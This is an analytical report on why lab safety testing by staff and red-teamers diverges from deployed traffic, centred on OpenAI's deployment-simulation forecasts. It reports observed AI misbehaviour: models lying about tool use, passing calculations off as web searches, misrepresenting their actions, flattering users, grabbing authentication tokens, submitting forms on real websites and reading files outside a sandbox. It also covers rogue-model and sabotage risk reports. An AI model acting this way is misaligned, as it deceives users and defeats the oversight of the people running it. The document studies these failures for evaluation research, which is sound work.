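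In the continuous sample of conversations behind Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use made up around 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical or investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m. If a model failed in 5 of every 1,000 personal conversations and 1 of every 1,000 others, its overall failure rate would be 2.4 per 1,000 on weekdays and about 3.0 at weekends. A lab that weighted its evaluation results by weekday traffic would therefore understate the rate for the whole week.

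The mix can also change within a few months. Anthropic (2026) took the sample for its March index from a single week, 5 to 12 February. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% since the previous index, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Coursework fell partly because of winter breaks in several countries, and personal use rose partly because casual users signed up around the time of a Super Bowl advertisement. Weights based on that week would underrepresent coursework during term.

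### How staff use the same models

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from staff use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In the survey, 55% said they used Claude every day to fix errors in code and 42% to understand existing code. Even non-technical employees used Claude Code mostly for debugging, which made up 51.5% of their transcripts.

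Staff also choose carefully which tasks to give a model. In interviews, engineers said they tended to hand over work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring. More than half of survey respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Records of their use therefore contain relatively few cases in which someone relies on an answer they cannot check.

The survey recruited 68 respondents through posts on internal Slack channels and 64 through direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams, so it was not a random sample. Anthropic warns that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and that respondents may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers weren't anonymous. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks specifically about AI use at work. An employee who talks to Claude about a divorce would not mention it there,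 and the Claude Code transcripts would be unlikely to include it either.

A newer study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), used the same measures to compare three groups of people who use OpenAI's products: individuals with personal accounts, members of outside organisations, and OpenAI's own workers. The table shows their use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, in June 2026.

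| Measure | Individuals | Outside organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens (Codex plus ChatGPT) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Agents produce a great many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If an employee's Codex agents wrote 499,000 tokens and ChatGPT answered a few questions in 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), Codex's share would be 99.8%. Staff may therefore still use ChatGPT quite often. Heavy users also dominate the token total. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts Codex's share at more than 85% for the average OpenAI worker, and the average lawyer or recruiter at the company is also above 85%.

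The gap between staff and the public is still large on every measure. Nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. OpenAI staff also used Codex more for research and business tasks than outside organisations, which concentrated more on writing code. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI as an unusually favourable setting, with cheap access, training sessions and workers who know the models well, and caution that its use does not represent a typical organisation.

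### People whom staff can hardly stand in for

Usage studies often leave out groups that are also almost absent from a lab's workforce, such as children. Chatterji and colleagues and OpenAI's 2026 adoption figures both exclude users under 18. Yet Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* reports that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Children who claim to be adults may remain in the usage data, but they are counted as adults. A lab therefore can't use staff testing or these data to determine what share of its traffic comes from children.

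In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for people in acute distress. The shares of weekly users come from *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*, and the two shares of messages come from The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). The last column multiplies the user shares by 700 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025.

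| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.05 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Not given | 1.05 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people more than once. If 3,000 lab employees showed these signs as often as the public does, about two would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and four or five would show signs of suicidal planning. They would be unlikely to confide in a work tool that their employer monitors. A random sample of 10,000 public messages would be only slightly better, with about five messages suggesting suicidal intent and one suggesting psychosis or mania. A lab that wants precise failure rates for these groups has to oversample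 them.

Small detection errors can also distort estimates of such rare signs. Suppose a detector flags every user with signs of psychosis or mania but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 700 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the estimated share would be 0.17% instead of 0.07%. Missed cases lower the estimate, and a detector can't find distress that someone never puts into words.

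Testers also have difficulty imitating someone who has spent months talking to the same chatbot. According to OpenAI's adoption figures, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they did at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Someone who sends ten messages a day would have a history of about 1,800 messages by then. *Helping people when they need it most* describes OpenAI's efforts to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations and its research into how to respond when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. A test that scores each conversation separately cannot detect failures that span multiple chats.

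People with little education are harder to count because usage records rarely include schooling. Anthropic's survey of Claude users suggests that research volunteers may not make up for this. Of the roughly 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic invited a random sample of users but then dropped infrequent users, and some kinds of people may have been more willing to answer.

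### Who the red-teamers are

OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts as early red-teamers for GPT-4. In the model's 2023 system card, it acknowledged that its selection favoured people with higher education or industry experience, who often had ties to English-speaking Western countries. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had reported on 324 US crowd workers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Although these participants came from outside the company, about two thirds had a college degree, roughly twice the share in the US population.

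More recent descriptions tend to be less precise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research which found that most employee red-teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical subjects, and evidence that most testing is in English. Because the paper is a critique of the field rather than a new survey, it gives no shares that a lab could use for weighting. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs attacks shows how much work the firm did, but not how varied its testers were.

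Demographic variety alone may not broaden a test set much. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI study but covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found no differences between the topics men and women raised that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic's Economic Index did find differences in how men and women work with Claude. After adjustment for occupation, Claude Code's share of sessions was 6.3 percentage points lower for women, and the share in which they handed over a whole task was 7.3 points lower. A lab that recruited equal numbers of men and women might therefore get similar topics from both, but different styles of interaction.

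### Whether the writer of a prompt changes the result

A direct experiment would give testers from different backgrounds the same model, instructions and time, then compare the failures they found. As a cheaper substitute, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had language models rewrite test questions in the style of 1,200 invented people without changing the questions' meaning. They started with 100 descriptions of jobs and interests and made 12 versions of each by varying details such as native language, age group or level of education.

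Ten models then answered the rewritten questions on three tests: questions about a conversation, common-sense reasoning and data-science programming. Truong and colleagues used versions rewritten in standard American English as a baseline. They also removed rewrites that had lost the information needed for a correct answer.

The style clearly affected accuracy. From the best quarter of personas to the worst, Qwen-3-32b's accuracy fell from 78% to 73% on common-sense questions and from 18% to 12% on programming. On the common-sense questions, errors rose by nearly a quarter. The study reports average gaps across models of 11 "percentage points" for common sense and 28 for programming, but these look like relative changes, since Qwen could not have lost 28 points from an accuracy of 18%.

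Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter on all three tests for at least six of the ten models. Nine of the fourteen had less than a high-school education, and four were elderly. Prompts from the lowest-scoring personas had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty, while those from the highest-scoring personas used more academic and technical language. Many lab employees probably write more like the highest-scoring personas. Anthropic's Economic Index estimates that public prompts asking for recipes or guidance take fewer than ten years of education to understand, compared with more than 16 for prompts about academic papers.

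Some of the results were close to null. Sorting 1,200 personas by score would produce a gap between top and bottom even if style had no effect, so a better test is whether different models score poorly with the same personas. They did on the conversation questions, where the correlation between models was 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on programming and only 0.07 on common sense, which suggests that few styles were consistently harder on the common sense questions. The ranking of the ten models also changed little, but they differed widely in ability, and closely matched models might change places more easily.

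These results measure accuracy and cannot be converted into rates of harmful answers. Truong and colleagues also caution that the personas reflect a language model's assumptions and may not match how real groups write. The rewrites had to use correct grammar, so the experiment provides little evidence about spelling mistakes or half-finished sentences. It does show that a test set written in one style can overstate how well a model performs, even when the set covers the right topics.

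### Whether expert testing errs on the safe side

A lab might reply that these differences make its tests stricter. Experts look for weaknesses, know which tricks work and keep trying, so the failure rate should be higher on their prompts than on the public's.

Skilled testers are often a harder test of a model than the public when the attack is deliberate. Majumdar and colleagues cite work suggesting that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If a model resists skilled attackers who have plenty of time, a casual user with the same harmful goal will probably fail too. The argument is weaker if the experts all know the same tricks, or if they work in English and the attacker does not.

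Tests built around known weak points tend to overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Examples include the emotional-reliance and mental-health tests that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added to the Production Benchmarks.

Specialists can help to cover groups they do not belong to. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and that its update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. The Star reports that expert evaluations found a smaller reduction, of 39 to 52% compared with GPT-4o. But clinicians know about patients from treating them, and an engineer who is very good at jailbreaks has no similar experience to draw on.

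Internal testers can miss failures that their own expertise prevents. In a study of seven months of work sessions, Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject. An expert may provide a missing detail, ask a better follow-up question or notice a mistake early. However, the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest, and on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Staff results on coding may therefore apply fairly well to other people who use Claude for code.

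Expertise also affects what happens after a bad answer. An Anthropic security engineer described one of Claude's proposed solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it looked good but an experienced person could see the problem. A beginner might have used it. The model would fail equally often for both users, but the beginner would be more likely to suffer the consequences.

The failure rate that experts find can be higher than the public average and still far too low for a particular group. Suppose experts' attacks succeed 1% of the time, while the model fails in 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Suppose also that 0.15% of public conversations involve a user at risk of self-harm, and that the model fails in 40% of these, as Fable 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulated long conversations through the API. The overall public failure rate would be about 0.16%, well below the experts'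 1%, but the rate for users at risk would be 40 times the experts' rate.

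## Test-based forecasts checked against deployed traffic

Because testers differ from users, a lab's forecasts are likely to be wrong, but only measurements after release can show by how much. To check a forecast fairly, the lab has to write down a predicted failure rate in advance and then measure the same failure in the same way in deployed traffic. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment appears to be the most detailed published attempt. Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then counted how often the models did.

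### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Deployment simulation starts from conversations that users had with the previous model. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
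3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader model, which flags the replies that show it. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader scores the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about tax, and the researchers sampled the second. GPT-5.4 would be given the first question, GPT-5.2's answer to it and the second question, and then write its own answer. The researchers would discard the third question because it may have been a reaction to GPT-5.2's answers. The method therefore tests one reply at a time and does not measure how users would have responded to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably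 improve the estimates.

Every message in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection, so the sample needs no weighting. Uncommon uses appear in it about as often as they did in recent traffic, and no tester has to think of them first.

### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs traffic from an earlier model, so the study compares forecast and real rates only for the last three releases.

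Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished work.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests in early March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not strictly before the release.

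### Whether a failure becomes more or less common

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of hard prompts from real traffic. The benchmarks cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in seven.

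The simulation's lead over the hard prompts, 12 correct forecasts to 7 out of 13, comes from only two categories. The simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong in five cases, three on extremism and two on violent wrongdoing. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard extremism prompts, so those prompts could not be used to predict a change in either direction, and the study counts a tie as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 of 10. Saturation is a real weakness of hard sets, but the simulation's lead is narrower than the full scores suggest.

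Both methods did about as well as chance on small changes. In the other 14 comparisons, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times. These errors matter less, since a change from 5.6 to 5.5 failures per 100,000 turns would hardly affect a decision.

To forecast whether a rate will rise or fall, the study compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so a steady bias in the simulation cancels out. For example, the simulation underestimated harassment for all four models, but it still predicted the direction of change correctly for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 56.0.

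### How often a failure occurs

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study. With an error of that size, a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to include the best and the worst, in failures per 100,000 turns.

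| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

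Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. However, almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some failures are always far more common than others. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

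The formal test had a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. If the forecast rate is *p* and the observed rate is *q*, the penalty per turn is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

and a lower penalty is better. The simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Common failures have the most influence on this score. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts cost the simulation more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Its greatest success was on lying about tools, which became three times as common, almost exactly as forecast.

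For each category, the team fitted a line to the results of three earlier models, relating the failure rate on hard prompts to the rate in traffic, and used it to estimate the new model's rate in traffic. The simulation was more accurate than these estimates in 6 of 9 categories. The next table shows both comparisons under three versions of the analysis. Each *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally accurate.

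| Version | Wins against no change | *p* | Wins against hard prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, before the team saw outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes that the team found after seeing the outcomes, one in the estimates from hard prompts and one in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues therefore advise against treating the last *p*-value as confirmation, even though it is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

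The study focuses more on the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of them, the simulation came closer to the real rate than the assumption of no change did. But this selection gives the simulation an advantage, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11.

A lab deciding on a release also can't know which categories will change, so it can only look for large changes in its forecasts. Based on the published rates, eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight were in the right direction. The other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) were forecast to fall but rose.

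OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included the early forecasts and described their main purpose as checking for worrying deterioration. Five kinds of failure became at least twice as common with GPT-5.4. The final forecasts correctly predicted increases in three of them (lying about tools, hate and extremism), but wrongly predicted decreases in calculator hacking and emotional reliance, in which the model encourages a harmful dependence on itself.

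The card also estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, a rate of 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower because its other safeguards would stop some violations, but the rate measured later was higher, at 63.4 per 100,000.

### Hard prompts and real traffic compared

A table in the study's appendix also shows how failure rates on hard prompts changed compared with those in traffic across the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

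| Kind of failure | Hard prompts, GPT-5.1 | Hard prompts, GPT-5.4 | Traffic per 100,000, GPT-5.1 | Traffic per 100,000, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% | 5.7% | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 29.4% | 21.0% | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 6.7% | 53.0 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% | 3.4% | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 14.5% | 16.9% | 11.3 | 13.7 |
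| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 2.9% | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% | 0.0% | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0 | 4.6 |

For hate, failures on the hard prompts fell by nearly two thirds while the rate in traffic stayed the same. For sexual content, failures on the hard prompts did not change while the rate in traffic doubled. Developers may have fixed the faults in the hard set without reducing others. Users may also have changed what they asked for, which would also affect the rate in traffic.

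No single factor converts the failure rate on hard prompts into the failure rate in deployed traffic. For GPT-5.4, the rate on hard prompts was about 60 times the rate in traffic for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. Conversion also does not work when a model no longer fails on the hard prompts. GPT-5.4's perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing led to an estimate of 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4.

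OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a gender bias test whose prompts are meant to be ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in typical use. The figures for forbidden content suggest that a fixed factor like this needs checking against traffic for each kind of failure and each new model.

### Where the errors came from

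A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ simulated rate on old conversations)

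The first ratio on the right isolates the environment, because the conversations come from the same deployment. The second isolates the change in conversations, because the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, say the real rate is 30, and the simulation gives 10 on new conversations and 15 on old ones. The simulated environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of three and the old conversations make it too high by a factor of 1.5, so the overall forecast is too low by a factor of two.

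For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused the largest errors. A perfect imitation of the product would have cut the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves real users, and says it has since corrected this. Tools pose a more lasting problem because their results depend on websites and files that keep changing. In a separate experiment with a coding agent used by its staff, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses.

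In survey research terms, the difference between the simulated and real environments is a measurement error. The change in conversations over time is mostly a coverage error, because the sampling frame contains past conversations and the target population is future ones. Coverage error mattered less than measurement error in this study.

That result applies to a very good sampling frame. The old and new conversations came from the same product, were only weeks or months apart, and went through the same filters. The study did not test prompts written by staff, so it gives no reason to expect a limit of 2.5 for them. A 2.5-fold error is also large enough to matter, since the real rate could be 50 failures per 100,000 when the forecast was 20. At most, a lab can conclude that once it samples recent traffic at random, a more realistic test environment will probably improve its forecasts more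 than a better sample would.

The age of the sample also matters. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts and other settings during these weeks, so the variation may not have come from users alone. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

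### What the check cannot detect

The study applies the same filters to its forecasts and its measurements after release. They exclude staff, Enterprise, API, Codex and Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, and users who opted out of data use. The published error figures therefore omit any coverage error the filters cause. For example, if the excluded uses made up 40% of all traffic and failed twice as often as the rest, the true failure rate would be 1.4 times the measured one, but a forecast that matched the measured rate would still count as having no error.

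Some of the omitted traffic probably differs from the traffic studied. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they want to keep private, and business customers attach documents and write their own system prompts. The study also covers only the Thinking models. On the hard prompts about illicit activities in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card, the faster Instant model failed 17.3% of the time and the Thinking model 4.7%.

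Test-based forecasts also cannot estimate failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 13,000 times a day. Estimates for slightly more common failures are very imprecise. The forecast of 1.3 cases of extremism per 100,000 turns seems to be based on about two flagged replies.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest a form of importance sampling but add that even this would not be enough if the failure depends on a new capability that old conversations never call for.

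### Finding a failure that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking is also the study's main evidence that a replay can find unexpected failures. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. The team's automated audit later found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. A replay can reveal behaviour that is absent from the older model's replies because the new model writes its own reply to each message. A tester who knew only the failures of earlier models would have had little reason to write a prompt for calculator hacking.

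This is a single success, found in hindsight, and it involved a fairly common failure, which was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study for GPT-5.1. A later estimate of the same behaviour's frequency was off by a factor of 21, which shows that a simulation can reveal a failure and still estimate its frequency very poorly.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns, and its audit of real conversations found none. The threshold depends on the audit catching every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 turns on average, and would have about a half-percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation is sound, but nobody has shown that the audit is that reliable, and one rediscovered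 failure is not enough to show it.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so OpenAI also tested a public substitute. WildChat holds about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

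Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than chance. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence of how a worse sampling frame affects forecasts, because only the source of the conversations changed. Using conversations that were at least two years old and came from a different group of volunteers increased the average error by about 40%, a modest increase for such an old collection.

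*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five models, found that 95% of estimates from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were worst in six categories linked to tools and long tasks, such as misrepresenting finished work, where raw errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, since the average error across all misaligned behaviours was only 3.6-fold.

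WildChat has few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as it did with real users. An old collection can therefore contain the kind of question that triggers a new failure.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four labs and used an OpenAI model to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit with invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether ordinary conversations carry information about dangerous situations or the audit's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults such as poor accuracy. They also warn that an OpenAI grader may be lenient towards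 other OpenAI models. A different OpenAI grader produced nearly the same ranking, but it could have the same bias.

No independent replication of the forecasts seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat simulation, but they cannot compare it with real failure rates unless a lab publishes them. Transluce, an outside group, will have closer access during a six-week project inside OpenAI. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026).

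### Other failures measured both offline and live

A few system cards allow a rougher version of the same check, because they report both a test on fixed prompts and a measurement on real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke sycophancy, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live trials, which gave some users the new model and others the old one, sycophancy was less common with the new model, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

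The agreement is close, although OpenAI called the live figures preliminary. The fixed set gave about the right relative improvement, but its scores are not frequencies, and the card does not include the live rates behind the percentages. The two user groups differed by 6 points, about as much as the fixed set differed from the free users (5 points).

Test results match traffic less closely for deception, which OpenAI defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 report results from several constructed tests alongside the share of replies that a monitor flagged in real or representative traffic.

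| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or representative traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | Not given | Not given | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34.1% | 54.0% |

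Between o3 and GPT-5, all the measures improved, but the constructed tests exaggerated the gain. Deception fell by a factor of 2.3 in traffic, 5.5 in tests with broken tools, and almost ten in tests with missing images. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools and missing information and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The tests therefore measured the situations the model had practiced most.

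Some of the constructed tests forecast the wrong direction of change between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Deception in traffic fell by almost four fifths, but it rose on the coding and missing-image tests. On missing-image prompts that also demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritised the required format over admitting that it could not see an image. On some coding tasks that did not match the code provided, the model tried to build the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably harmless. Prompts modelled on real cases of deception correctly showed a fall, but only of about half.

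The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to judge because the figures come from different cards, and OpenAI may have changed the tests or the monitor in between. Taken at face value, deception in traffic more than tripled, while the results for impossible coding tasks and broken tools barely changed. Calculator hacking may account for part of the increase. It requires a working browser and a simple sum to calculate, and neither test was designed to provide them.

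## Staff use as evidence about risks inside the lab

OpenAI excluded its own employees from its ChatGPT forecasts, which makes sense for a claim about the public. But some safety claims are about what a model might do inside the lab, where agents write code, run experiments and can access internal systems. Staff use is the target population for those claims, so a lab that wants to know whether an agent will damage its research should study its own engineers' sessions. Even a very large sample of everyday public requests, such as requests for recipes, would provide almost no evidence about that risk.

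The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, assesses the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions, from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims about catastrophic harm from internal and external usage and argues that external usage is the less likely source.

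The same records can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. In a pilot version of these risk reports, Anthropic (2025) considered several routes to disaster, including a rogue model that keeps running inside the company and a model that distorts decisions in a major government. Anthropic's engineers are the right people to observe for the first, but their coding sessions provide little evidence of how the model would behave in a government. Yet according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot's overall claim covered both internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

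### What staff notice while they work

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from those models at "very low, but not fully negligible". They count ordinary staff use as informal monitoring, alongside automatic monitoring of Claude Code and checks on proposed changes to shared code. Informal monitoring works only if people notice when a model does something odd.

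Suppose that 3,000 employees each give a model five tasks a day and notice one in ten cases of misconduct. Misconduct that occurs in one task in 1,000 would happen about 15 times a day, and somebody would notice it on most days. Misconduct that occurs in one task in a million would go unnoticed for about 670 working days on average. Heavy daily use is therefore good evidence against common, obvious misconduct but weak evidence against rare misconduct. It is weaker still against sabotage that looks like an honest mistake, because staff would notice far fewer than one case in ten. Engineers also tend to delegate work that is easy to check, which makes misconduct easier to spot but means that staff use includes few high-stakes tasks.

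Staff use does turn up real problems. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use, meaning that it too readily collected credentials that give access to other systems. Customers' agents can also reach credentials, so even a few such cases are a useful warning.

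Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, including a type in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases involved US government websites, although Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. An agent that works for a lab's staff can therefore also affect outsiders. The report groups these cases by type and draws on both evaluations and internal use, so it provides examples but no failure rate for either.

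Outside partners can catch problems that staff miss. One partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this case and other recent ones.

### Anthropic's monitoring of internal traffic

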